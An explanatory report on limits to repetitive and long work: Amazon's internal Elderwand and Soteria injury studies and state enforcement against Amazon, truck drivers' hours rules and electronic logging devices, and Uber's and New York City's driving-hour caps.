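Heat stops protect workers from the weather, but workers can also get hurt when software assigns them the same small task thousands of times. Around 2021, a team at Amazon calculated how many items a warehouse worker could pick in a shift before the load on the lower back became excessive, and designed software to enforce that limit. Amazon tried the idea on a small scale but never adopted the limit.

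Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's proposed limit on repeated movements comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate committee responsible for health and labour. Its evidence is incomplete, because only eight of the 285 documents Amazon gave the committee over 18 months concerned Amazon's studies of speed and injury. The staff learned of those studies from an Amazon employee's testimony in a Washington State safety case, and received none of the related emails. The staff were not neutral either. In the letter that opened the inquiry, reproduced in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, the chairman, Bernie Sanders, had already blamed "unacceptable corporate greed". The internal documents the staff quote are therefore stronger evidence than the staff's comments on them.

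### 1,940 picks in a shift

The study, Project Elderwand, covered pickers in Amazon's robotic warehouses. A picker stands at a workstation while robots bring tall containers of goods, often one right after another. The picker finds the right item and moves it to a bin for packing. The software that runs this process is a dispatch system, like those that send orders to couriers, but it has even more control over the pace because a picker can't take an item that hasn't arrived.

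The Elderwand team estimated how much compression builds up in the lower back over a shift and compared it with a recommended ceiling. They put the upper limit at 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after subtracting two half-hour breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift, or 266 an hour, and exceeded 3,000 a shift at some sites. The limit was the top of a range that started at 1,690, so it was not especially cautious. The team estimated that it would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, nerves and joints) by 19.1%.

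That figure appears to be the percentage cut in picks. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 removes 458, or 19.1%. The estimate therefore seems to assume that risk is proportional to picks. But the team also reported that every additional 100 picks in a shift raised injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, 458 fewer picks would lower the risk by only 3 to 4%.

With either figure, the limit may not reduce a warehouse's total injuries, because somebody still has to pick the other 458 items. Suppose 6.6 in every 100 pickers suffer a serious injury each year, the rate that Sanders's letter gives for Amazon's warehouses in 2022. A warehouse with 500 pickers would then have 33 serious injuries a year. Under the limit, it would need about 618 pickers to handle the same volume of orders. If risk is proportional to picks, each picker would be 19.1% less likely to be injured, and the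 warehouse would still have 33 injuries. If each picker were only 4% less likely to be injured, it would have 39.

The limit would reduce the total only if risk climbs more steeply at high counts, or if the extra pickers come from jobs that are at least as dangerous. A ceiling on back compression assumes a steeper climb, but neither of the team's two risk estimates includes one. Even if risk doesn't climb this way, the limit would spread the strain more fairly by reducing the load on people who make more than 3,000 picks a shift.

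### A screen that stops sending work

Since May 2021, an Amazon program called Mind & Body Moments had put a message on workers' screens for 30 seconds every hour, suggesting a stretch or a breathing exercise. The Elderwand team proposed to turn these suggestions into compulsory breaks. The software would track each picker's pace, and if a picker was on pace to exceed 1,940 picks in a shift, the screen would tell them to rest and assign no more items until the break ended. The limit would have been a hard constraint, applied no matter how many orders were waiting.

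Someone who picks 266 items an hour reaches 1,940 after about 7.3 hours. To stay within that number, pickers would have needed to rest for the remaining 1.7 hours of the shift, or about 11 and a half minutes in every hour if spread evenly. The existing messages added up to four and a half minutes a shift, enough time for about 20 picks. People can make up for a short pause by working faster afterwards, so the software would have had to lengthen the breaks as the count rose.

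### What the trial could find out

The Elderwand team warned that launching at 25 sites at once "could have a huge operational impact". It proposed a smaller "pre-pilot" to identify unintended consequences for operations. The team would measure success by how much the breaks disrupted operations and whether they harmed workers' or customers' experience. It noted that the sample would be too small to show statistically whether the limit reduced injuries.

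Amazon has given different explanations of what happened next. Its lawyers told the committee in May 2024 that the team had found the software's suggested microbreaks ineffective, and in October that the tool had not worked effectively. They cited an Amazon witness who testified that the software could not enforce the upper limit because of how it sampled people's work. After the report came out, Amazon said it had run the pilot to learn whether forced breaks slowed the pace of work and affected musculoskeletal disorders, and that the intervention proved "ineffective".

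The technical explanation is plausible, because software built to show a 30-second message would barely slow anyone down. The claim about injuries is much weaker, because the team had said in advance that the trial could not measure them. If the software never held anyone to 1,940 picks, the trial also did not test the limit.

The Senate HELP Committee's summary also overreaches. It implies that Amazon dropped the limit after testing its effect on "customer experience", but the committee's staff later concede that they don't know whether the trial measured that. Amazon's senior ergonomics manager, who led Elderwand according to the company's lawyers, testified that he did not know whether the pre-pilot had taken place.

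Amazon could have enforced Elderwand's limit without the faulty break software, by lowering the pace it expected of pickers or programming the robots to stop bringing containers to anyone who had reached the limit. It says it pursued other ways to reduce strain, and that its software now directs people to pick and store goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height. By its account, this has cut the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. This helps workers without requiring anyone to slow down, but Elderwand's limit would have removed 19.1% of the average picker's movements. If force on the back builds up in proportion to picks, the change in shelf heights provides about a quarter of the relief that the limit would have.

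Amazon also kept the hourly messages, which it had approved for more than 450 sites in 12 countries by 2021. The Elderwand team had reported no reduction in recorded musculoskeletal injuries from the messages.

### When Amazon stopped disciplining slow workers

Project Soteria, a much larger study, tried to find out why injury rates in Amazon's warehouses unexpectedly fell 40% below their 2019 level in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees, using 42 variables that included the weight people lifted, the number of items they handled and the disciplinary write-ups they received.

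In jobs such as picking and packing, Amazon normally ranks people by the number of items they process, and its software automatically writes up the slowest 5%. In October 2020 a worker also had to be below half the expected rate to be written up. Repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal. In early March 2020 Amazon stopped monitoring rates and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, which lasted until May. It paused the write-ups about two weeks after making those changes.

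The team concluded that the pause had lowered injury rates. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. Time off also appeared to help, as every 15 extra hours of flexible time was associated with a 15% lower chance of reporting an injury.

The team asked Amazon's leaders to keep the pause while it studied the question further, and apparently also asked them to test more generous time off. The leaders rejected both ideas and asked for "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. The team then proposed writing up only the slowest 3%. Amazon made that change in October 2020, but by September 2024 it had gone back to 5%.

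In August 2020 the team also tried to "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. It set the threshold at the existing level of injuries, so every gain in safety went toward a higher picking rate. The team calculated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries if Amazon changed seven other things, including increasing unpaid time off by more than 600%, filling every post, and issuing far more write-ups, which the same team had linked to injuries. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

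The table shows how far apart the figures for pickers in robotic warehouses are.

| Pace | Picks an hour | Picks in nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Elderwand, bottom of the range | 188 | 1,690 |
| Elderwand, upper limit | 216 | 1,940 |
| Average that Elderwand measured | 266 | 2,398 |
| Soteria, rate in 2020 | 282 | 2,538 |
| Soteria, "maximum achievable rate" | 341 | 3,069 |
| Expected rate that three pickers reported to the committee | 350 | 3,150 |

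Soteria's maximum is 58% above Elderwand's limit because the Soteria team took the current number of injuries as given, while the Elderwand team asked how much load a back can bear.

Amazon denies that it demands an unsafe pace. It says that it bases expectations on what a site's team is accomplishing in a given week, adjusted for the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority are already doing. But an expectation set this way has no upper limit, because if pickers speed up to stay out of the slowest 5%, the average rises and so does the expectation.

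The Senate HELP Committee also reports that Amazon does not adjust its rates in extreme heat. Amazon replies that nearly all employees in its North American fulfilment centres work in climate-controlled buildings. A slower pace would protect the rest against heat as well as strain.

### Job rotation and slower robots

The Soteria team tested another remedy at a warehouse in Washington State between April and June 2021. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift in a different job, and musculoskeletal injuries fell by half. The average pace dropped from 300 picks an hour to 260 but had risen above its starting level by the end of the trial.

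Rotation works much like Elderwand's limit. Someone who spends a quarter of a nine-hour day elsewhere has 6.75 hours left for picking. That makes 2,025 picks at 300 an hour and 1,755 at 260, so pickers ended up close to 1,940 without any software counting their movements. Earlier research at Amazon had suggested a cap of 1,900 picks, but the company declined to set one and instead limited the time people spent in the job.

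Halving injuries is impressive, but one warehouse has few injuries in three months, so the drop could be due to chance. If the site normally had eight such injuries in that time, it would have four or fewer by luck about one time in ten. Rotation also moves people into other jobs that may strain the same muscles. A larger trial would have lost little output, given how quickly the pace recovered. Amazon considered expanding the program to eight more sites for 2022, but the committee found no evidence that it became permanent. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation.

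In 2022 the team proposed slowing the robots so that 10 to 15 seconds would pass before each new container arrived. The effect would depend on how many items a picker takes from each container. At 266 picks an hour, an item takes about 13.5 seconds. If a picker took three items per container, a 10-second gap would reduce the pace to about 214 an hour, just under Elderwand's limit. With one item per container, the same gap would reduce it to 153. The software would therefore have to adjust the gaps to the work, but a worker afraid of a write-up couldn't skip them as they could a message on a screen.

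### Core AI's rebuttal

Amazon never ran the trial of slower robots. Heather MacDougall, then its vice president for workplace health and safety, had asked Core AI, a team of Amazon economists, engineers and scientists, to audit Soteria. In July 2022, after the team presented its proposal, Amazon's leaders also asked Core AI for an independent analysis of Soteria's data, which covered May 2020 to March 2022.

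Core AI disputed that speed had a statistically significant causal effect on injuries. In its analysis, workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI hypothesized that workers differ in "frailty", an intrinsic likelihood of injury, and that frailer people also tend to be less skilled and slower. It recommended halting the pilot, and Amazon did so.

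Austin Nichols, an economist on the Core AI team, later criticised Soteria's earlier work in testimony. He thought Soteria had failed to control for other factors that changed at the same time as the one under study, and disagreed that the pause in write-ups had caused the fall in injuries.

Amazon calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and says it never used the paper. It argues that the committee's premise is wrong because injuries fell while deliveries got faster. Between 2019 and 2023, its rate of recordable injuries (those that need more than basic first aid) fell by 28% in the United States, and its rate of injuries that made a worker miss at least one day of work fell by 75%. Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and cutting out steps, not to pushing people harder.

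### Testing both analyses

Core AI compared different people, but the effect of a pace limit depends on how each person's risk changes with pace. Suppose one worker handles 250 items an hour with a 3% chance of injury in a year, and another handles 100 with a 6% chance. If both have to work a fifth faster and their risks rise by a fifth, to 3.6% and 7.2%, the faster worker is still half as likely to get injured. Core AI's finding could therefore be correct even if a pace limit would prevent injuries.

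Injured people also slow down. A Pennsylvania worker who had hurt his shoulder told the committee that his rate had fallen from 212 picks an hour to 55. If people like him report an injury on a slow day, working slowly appears dangerous. Core AI could not follow a worker over time, so it compared pace and injuries within a single day, and it acknowledged that some people might report injuries after slowing down.

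Staff departures may also distort the picture. According to Sanders's letter, Amazon has regularly had staff turnover of 150% a year. If people who can't tolerate a fast pace leave soon after joining, the fastest workers who remain will be unusually robust.

Core AI also had no data on the pace Amazon expected of people, only on the pace they achieved. It conceded that workers with high targets might rush and get hurt more often for each item they handle. Two people who each pick 250 items an hour may face different injury risks if one is comfortable and the other is struggling to reach a target of 300.

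Soteria's study has serious weaknesses of its own, and Nichols was right to raise confounding. The pause in write-ups came within weeks of unlimited time off, an end to rate monitoring and the start of a pandemic. Workers may also have been less willing to visit a first-aid room or a doctor in those months, which would have reduced recorded injuries. The team tried to separate these influences statistically, but Amazon changed its policies across the company at about the same time, so there were no unaffected warehouses for comparison.

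The finding that a write-up doubles a worker's risk has the same flaw as Core AI's finding. Someone with a sore back might slow down, get written up for it, and report the injury a week later. The write-up would then have been an early sign of the injury, not its cause.

A third internal study, from 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses and a weak one or none at several other kinds of site. An Amazon witness objected that the study did not account for factors such as how long people had worked there. The objection is fair, but the robotic sites are also the ones where machines set the pace.

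Amazon's injury rates have fallen as its deliveries have become faster, but this doesn't settle whether a faster pace hurts pickers either. If deliveries are faster because stock is better placed, as the company says, then delivery speed doesn't measure how fast pickers work. The committee also disputes how good Amazon's injury record is, calculating that its warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own warehouses in that comparison average 1,400.

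Core AI's criticisms cannot explain the decisions of 2020, because Amazon's leaders rejected Soteria's first proposals two years before Core AI looked at the method. The recorded reason for the rejection is productivity. The claim that Amazon never used Soteria also fits poorly with the cut from 5% to 3%, which came two months after the team recommended it.

Amazon could have tested Elderwand's effect on injuries in a randomised trial. By the usual statistical standards, and again assuming a 6.6% injury rate, detecting a 19% reduction in serious injuries would take roughly 6,000 pickers in each of two groups for a year, or more if Amazon assigned whole warehouses to one group or the other. Detecting a 4% reduction would take about 145,000 in each group. Amazon has more than 740,000 warehouse workers in the United States, so it could have tested Elderwand's larger estimate, but probably not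 the smaller one.

Core AI favoured experiments, but only with measures that would reduce injuries "without substantially impairing productivity". It suggested a trial of more paid breaks or more flexible unpaid time off, then dropped that idea in favour of safety meetings, where workers watch short videos on topics such as stretching and diet. Amazon tested holding the meetings every two weeks instead of every four for people in their first six months, and concluded that the more frequent meetings reduced recordable musculoskeletal injuries. The company could therefore measure injuries in a trial when the remedy took little working time.

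None of these studies proves that 1,940 is the right limit or gives a good reason to have no limit. If Core AI is right that some people are more prone to injury, that is a reason to set a lower limit for them, as heat standards do for new workers.

### Safety regulators against Amazon's pace

Washington State tried to use general safety law to challenge the pace of work at Amazon. In 2021 and 2022 its Department of Labor & Industries issued four citations at three Amazon sites. At the Kent warehouse, inspectors examined 12 work processes and found a serious risk of back, shoulder, wrist or knee injury in 10 of them, according to the department's *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). The department fined the company 60,000 dollars and called the violation wilful. At the Sumner delivery station, inspectors wrote that the pace made it "impractical" to follow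 Amazon's training in safe lifting, The Columbian reported.

Amazon contested the citations in a months-long trial, and in July 2024 Stephen Pfeifer, a judge of the state's appeals board, threw them out. *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), a summary by the Washington Retail Association, a trade body, says that he judged Amazon's safety programs robust and the state's evidence unpersuasive. He found no substantial link between the high injury rates and particular jobs, and he found that the state had not shown the pace was hazardous. The full board upheld the result that October. The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* reports that the department said it would appeal to the superior court, which can retry the case on the same record.

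The ruling is a success for Amazon, because the judge heard about Soteria and its flaws and still had weeks of other evidence to weigh. But the state had to prove that the pace was dangerous, and its failure to do so does not show that the pace is safe. If the rules set a numerical limit, a regulator would only have to count picks to find a violation.

Washington did win one procedural point in March 2023, when a federal judge in Seattle ruled that the state could require Amazon to fix hazards while its appeal was pending, GlobeSt (2023) reported. Amazon had sued over the requirement. Under federal rules, an employer that contests a citation can delay fixing the hazard, and the Senate HELP Committee says Amazon contests most of the citations it receives.

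OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, came closest to Elderwand's idea in early 2023, when it recommended fewer repetitions and more rest breaks at several Amazon warehouses. Its maximum fine for a serious violation is a little over $16,000. Under Elderwand's limit, the example warehouse would need 118 more pickers, who would cost $4.7 million a year if each cost $40,000. A company that compared only those two sums would pay the fine. In December 2024, days after the Senate report, the US Labor Department announced a settlement of its ergonomics cases at ten Amazon warehouses. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and to take measures against ergonomic hazards at its warehouses across the country.

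### Laws that make quotas visible

California took a different approach in a 2021 law. Warehouse employers must tell workers in writing about any quota, including the number of tasks per hour and the discipline for missing it, according to Insurance Journal's *California Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon $6M for Violating Warehouse Quotas Law* (2024). The law also bans quotas that are dangerous or keep people from meals, rest breaks or the toilet.

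In May 2024 the state's labour commissioner cited Amazon for breaking this law at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. 404 Media reports 59,017 violations, fined at $100 each for a total of $5.9 million. The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers over six months, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, so the fine was about $2,000 per worker.

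Amazon said it has no fixed quotas because it evaluates people over a long period and relative to others at the site. The commissioner answered that comparing workers with their colleagues is still a quota if they face discipline for falling short. In Jefferson Public Radio's *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024), one worker described such a system, saying that people who miss their rate get a write-up or "a verbal coaching". Amazon appealed, and in June 2024 it was waiting for a hearing.

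The dispute is central to regulating software that ranks workers. An employer can easily disclose a fixed quota of 300 an hour. When the expected pace depends on colleagues' output, workers can't know in advance what pace will keep them out of the slowest 5%, and an employer can argue that it has nothing to disclose. Under the commissioner's reading, the law covers these rankings too. If the appeal overturns that reading, any warehouse could avoid the law by replacing its quotas with rankings.

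The citations are for missing notices, not the pace itself. Amazon could comply by giving every picker written notice of a rate of 350 an hour. The state would then have to prove that 350 is dangerous, and Washington lost on that point. Notice still helps workers, because a picker who knows the official rate can compare it with Elderwand's 216, show it to a doctor or bring it to a union.

New York, Oregon and Washington have similar laws, and *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, a note by the employment law firm Littler, lists Rhode Island as the newest state to join them. A bill in Congress, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would extend the same rights nationwide and require OSHA to write a standard on musculoskeletal hazards. Since June 2025, New York has also required large warehouse employers to examine jobs that may cause musculoskeletal injuries and reduce the risks they find. The law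 lets employers decide how much to slow the work.

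## Driving-hours limits for truck and ride-hailing drivers

Unlike Amazon's pickers, American truck drivers have worked under a numerical legal limit since 1938. For most of that time they recorded their own hours on paper, and some falsified their records to appear compliant. Since December 2017, most trucks have had to carry a device that automatically records driving time. Drivers then broke the hours rules much less often, but over the first eight months crashes did not fall as the government had forecast.

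### The limits and the device

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates American trucking. FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* gives these main limits for drivers who carry goods:

- They may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty.
- They may not drive after the 14th hour since coming on duty, even if they spent part of that time off duty.
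- They must stop driving for 30 minutes once they have driven for 8 hours.
- They may not drive after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 days.

The 14-hour window keeps running while a driver eats or waits for a warehouse to load the truck. The 30-minute break is only a break from driving, so a driver can spend it unloading freight. In adverse conditions, a driver may add up to two hours to both the 11-hour driving limit and the 14-hour window. This allows longer days when driving is hardest, but it also spares drivers from rushing through a snowstorm to reach a truck stop before their hours run out.

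The scientific evidence for these limits is weaker than their precise numbers suggest. Annette Sandberg, who ran FMCSA from 2002 to 2006 and oversaw major revisions of the rules, says regulators had to rely heavily on sleep studies of factory workers, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. Unlike factory workers, many truck drivers sleep in their trucks instead of going home after a shift.

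The electronic logging device connects to the truck's engine and records when the truck is moving. Drivers and their companies can make limited edits, but neither can change the original record. The device can't detect whether the driver of a parked truck is asleep or loading boxes, so companies must also keep documents such as dispatch records and receipts. Trucks built before model year 2000 are exempt, and companies that already used an older type of recorder could keep it for two more years. Strict enforcement, with heavier penalties, began on 1 April 2018.

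FMCSA (2015) forecast that its rule requiring electronic logging devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It valued the avoided crashes at 572 million dollars a year, less than a third of the rule's annual cost of 1.8 billion dollars. The rule's expected benefits exceeded its cost because FMCSA also expected it to save the industry 2.4 billion dollars a year in paperwork.

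### What dispatchers do with the remaining hours

A dispatch system can subtract a driver's recorded hours from the legal limits and use the hours left as a hard constraint. Suppose a driver has 6 hours of driving and 7 hours of the 14-hour window left. A load that needs 5 hours on the road and 1 hour at the warehouse fits, because it takes 6 hours in all. If the warehouse takes 3 hours, the job takes 8, which exceeds the 7 hours left in the window, and the software should offer it to someone else. A dispatcher who underestimates the waiting time can strand a driver short of the destination.

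Companies can also use the records to get more driving out of each person. *Utilization of the American Truck Driver* (2020), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project, applied machine learning to six months of raw logs to find ways for managers to do that. In such an analysis, a driver who usually stops after eight hours has three unused hours. The LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the government's mandate became the basis for companies' own surveillance, because the devices they had to buy came with many other monitoring functions.

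The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's 2015 rule on electronic logging devices forbids companies to use information from the device to push drivers into breaking the hours limits, or into driving while ill or too tired to be safe. Drivers can file a written complaint, and the equipment must have a mute function so that messages don't wake someone in the sleeper berth. The hours limits are easy to program into a dispatch system, but the ban on pushing tired drivers is harder because the number of hours left doesn't measure fatigue. A driver who lay awake all night starts the day with the same 11 driving hours as one who slept well.

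### Fewer violations, but no fewer crashes

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether the devices made roads safer, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study compared changes at eight of these companies with changes at small companies, which had mostly waited until the law forced them to install devices. Anything that affected all trucks alike, such as a busy year for freight, should show up in both groups.

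Compliance improved quickly. Inspectors found hours violations in 6% of inspections before the mandate, 3.8% during the first months of light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement, Supply Chain Dive reports. Among owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, the share of inspections that found an intentional violation, such as a false log, was 10.6%, then 8.0%, then 6.0%, according to *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* in MH&L News. The three researchers suspect that this share levelled off because inspections are rare enough for some drivers to take the risk.

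Crashes and unsafe driving moved the other way. The table compares average weeks in roughly the first eight months of 2017 and of 2018.

| | Owner-operators | Companies with 2 to 6 trucks | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | +11.6% | Roughly the same rise | Slight fall, within chance |
| Unsafe driving violations | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |

These are raw changes. After accounting for freight volumes and the number of small companies on the road, the researchers still found no improvement among small companies compared with large ones. Their published estimate of the rise in unsafe driving violations among single-truck companies is 26%, according to a summary by the University of Arkansas, so some of the raw 43.4% increase probably had other causes.

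The evidence that crashes did not fall is stronger than the evidence that they rose. Supply Chain Dive reports that the accident rate went up for companies of every size during light enforcement, then fell by 0.8% under strict enforcement. No simple account of the devices' effect explains both changes. The data end after five months of strict enforcement, and the comparison group has only eight companies.

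The forecast of 26 lives saved a year is hard to check because the number is small. A federal study cited in the 2015 rule found that truck driver fatigue was a factor in crashes that killed an average of 85 people a year between 2005 and 2009. Saving 26 lives would have prevented almost a third of those deaths, but it would barely show among the several thousand people who die in truck crashes each year. For the same reason, the 5.4% rise in fatal truck crashes per mile between 2016 and 2020, which FreightWaves mentions as a sign that the mandate has fallen short, is weak evidence. That period also begins before the mandate took effect and ends in the pandemic. The devices may well have prevented some crashes caused by tired drivers while hurried drivers caused others.

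### Pay by the mile

Scott and colleagues attribute the extra speeding to how drivers are paid. Most long-distance drivers earn by the mile, so the limit on hours reduces their income unless they drive faster. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour now has to average more than 65 to cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours. Criminologists call this offence displacement, in which people who can no longer get away with one violation switch to another that nobody is monitoring.

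A trip described by FreightWaves shows how little spare time a driver can have. Lisa and Lee Schmitt, a couple who drive together, came on duty at a Minnesota egg supplier at 9 a.m., but a trailer repair and slow loading kept them there until 2 p.m. They had to stop driving by 11 p.m., and their customer in Iowa, about six hours away, expected them at 9 the next morning. They arrived at 8:30 p.m. If they had run out of time half an hour short of their destination, the compulsory ten hours off would have made them half an hour late, and a late truck can wait hours for a new slot. Lee Schmitt says drivers used to go over the limit in such cases, but that "99% of the people would go to bed when they were tired".

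Waiting also seems to make driving more dangerous. FreightWaves cites a 2018 federal study in which every extra 15 minutes at a warehouse raised the expected crash rate by 6.2%. Drivers generally wait up to two hours without pay at each stop, which leaves them fewer hours to earn.

The trucking industry disputed the finding on speed. Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after and found a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry, CCJ reports. He credits systems that let the office see how fast each truck is going, which companies often buy with the logging device. He did not dispute the findings on crashes.

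Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counted. Bryan's total covers the whole industry, including owner-operators, who have no office to call and complain about speeding. He also compares autumn and winter with spring and summer, and his "before" period includes more than three months in which the devices were already compulsory. Scott and colleagues compared the same months in two years. But the two analyses conflict on one point, because Scott and colleagues saw speeding rise among fleets of all sizes once enforcement became strict. FMCSA data reported by FreightWaves show the share of drivers with speeding violations rising from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023. By then nearly everyone had a device, so the devices alone can't explain that rise.

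If drivers make up lost hours by speeding, regulators could limit speed too. The research foundation of the owner-operators' association agreed that electronic logging devices had not improved safety, but warned that safety advocates might use the study to argue for speed limiters, according to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*. The U.S. Department of Transportation says the government has withdrawn its proposal for speed limiters on heavy vehicles because trucks moving slower than the surrounding traffic are a hazard.

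Paying drivers for their time would remove the reason to hurry without any new device. It would also make warehouse delays expensive for someone other than the driver. The logging devices record how long a truck waits at a customer's gate, so trucking companies have the evidence to charge for it. FreightWaves found that this had not happened, partly because it would raise the price of almost everything that trucks carry.

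### Looser rules, and false logs

Scott and colleagues recommended more flexible hours, especially for small companies, which can't afford to leave spare trailers at a customer's site to be loaded in advance. The rules have become more flexible. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) lets drivers take the 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving instead of 8 hours on duty, and gives them a longer driving window in adverse conditions.

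FMCSA is preparing two pilot programmes. One will let drivers pause the 14-hour window. The other will let them split their ten hours of rest into any two periods, provided one includes at least five consecutive hours in the sleeper berth. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) reports that nine drivers tested the second programme's procedures between April and June 2026, and that both programmes will open fully in 2027.

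A pause would have helped the Schmitts during their five hours at the egg supplier, but it would also lengthen the working day. A driver who came on duty at 9 in the morning and could stop the clock for three hours could still be driving at 2 the next morning. Whether that is safe depends on whether the driver slept during the pause, which the device can't record.

Some companies evade the limit by falsifying the log on a truck's electronic logging device (ELD). *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 FMCSA struck 133 devices off its list of approved models, the most it had ever removed at once, compared with 38 in all of 2025. The agency alleges that some suppliers ran a support line that would erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was on the road, and that others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed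 trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, because recording less driving time for the same distance implies a higher speed. If ten hours at 65 miles an hour are logged as five hours at 130, the driver appears to have six legal hours left, and a dispatch system that relies on the log will offer that driver another load.

Manufacturers certify their own devices, which is how such products reached the list. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, wants independent certification instead. FMCSA began vetting devices more strictly in December 2025.

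Cheating on this scale means that inspections undercount violations, since a well-forged log passes. It also bears on the argument that hours violations matter little for safety. Fleets that inspectors had cited for tampering had a 56% higher crash rate, according to a Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance study cited in FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026). The same fleets also had higher rates of out-of-service orders, which take unsafe drivers or vehicles off the road (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). Fatigue may explain part of the difference in crashes, but companies that forge their logs may well neglect vehicle maintenance too.

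### Uber's cut-off

In ride-hailing, the app that assigns trips can also enforce the limit. Uber says that since February 2018 its US app has counted each driver's time on the road, given warnings as the limit approaches, and gone offline for six hours once the total reaches 12 hours. This makes the limit a hard constraint within Uber's own system.

Uber chose the threshold itself, and it chose a different one in Britain a few weeks earlier. The limits also measure different things.

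| Limit in 2018 | Hours | Time that counts | Rest before the count restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, United Kingdom | 10 | From accepting a trip to completing it | 6 hours |
| Uber, United States | 12 | Most driving, including stops at red lights | 6 hours |
| Lyft, United States | 14 | Driving | 6 hours |
| New York City's rule | 10 in any 24 hours | Time with a passenger in the car | 8 hours |

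Uber's required six-hour break after 12 hours of driving is short, since it has to cover the trip home, meals and sleep. Truck drivers get ten hours. Someone who took only the required break could drive for Uber 112 hours a week, nearly twice what a truck driver may work in seven days. Few people want to drive that much. Uber said that nearly 60% of its American drivers used the app for less than ten hours a week, and New York City found in 2016 that only 3% of its licensed drivers typically drove more than 12 hours a day. But the city licensed more than 155,000 drivers, so the 3% a limit is meant for could be over 4,500 people.

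Those drivers can also get round Uber's limit most easily, because many of them work for several apps. Business Insider's *Uber is now forcing its drivers to take a long break* noted at the time that a determined driver could switch to Lyft on reaching the limit. Uber does not track hours driven for competitors, according to *Uber is Trying to Keep Drowsy Drivers off the Road* (Dodge, 2018). In theory, a driver could spend 12 hours on Uber, 6 on Lyft while Uber's count restarted, and then go back to Uber. Uber's app would register a full rest period, and Lyft's 14-hour limit would never apply. Nobody could keep that up for long, but a day of 12 hours on one app and 4 on the other is realistic, and each company would see only its own part. Meituan's compulsory log-off for couriers also fails to count work on other apps.

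### How New York adds up the hours

New York City can count hours across companies because it licenses the drivers and collects the trip records. Its Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) long had a 12-hour limit, but it covered only yellow taxis, and any break restarted the count. The TLC began rewriting the rule after a fatal crash in 2015. Since 2017, the rule has barred all taxi and ride-hailing drivers from carrying passengers for more than 10 hours in any 24, or more than 60 hours between Monday and Sunday. The daily count restarts after eight hours without a passenger.

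Each company sends the TLC the driver's licence number and the time of every pickup and drop-off. The TLC adds up the hours from all trips under that licence, across all companies and cars. A driver who has carried passengers for six hours with one company and five with another has reached 11 hours and broken the limit.

Only the driver is fined, however. NYC TLC's *Fatigued Driving Prevention Frequently Asked Questions* uses this example and explains that neither company is liable, because each is responsible only for the trips it dispatched. If one company had dispatched all 11 hours, it would owe 200 dollars for every trip that began after the tenth hour. According to the Rules of the City of New York's *Operations*, the driver's fine is 50 to 75 dollars for exceeding the limit by an hour and rises to 400 dollars for exceeding it by more than four. Three violations of four hours or more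 in a month also bring a suspension of 5 to 15 days.

Counting only time with passengers avoids counting hours twice when a driver uses two apps, because the driver can wait for trips on both at once but can't carry passengers for both at once. However, it leaves out much of the working day. The TLC illustrates its method with a driver who carries two passengers between 7:05 and 7:55, for a total of 35 minutes. At that pace, 10 hours with passengers take more than 14 hours of work, and 60 hours take about 86. Cruising for a fare doesn't count, even in heavy traffic, although it is just as tiring as driving a passenger.

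The TLC planned to collect data first, then send warnings, and issue summonses from late 2018 at the earliest. It is unclear how many drivers now exceed the limits. New York City's *Vacca Stats* (2025) counts 1,444 summonses under ten rules in September 2025, mostly for traffic and licensing offences, and the hours rule is not one of the ten. But the list sorts summonses by police precinct, so it may omit any that the TLC issues from trip records.

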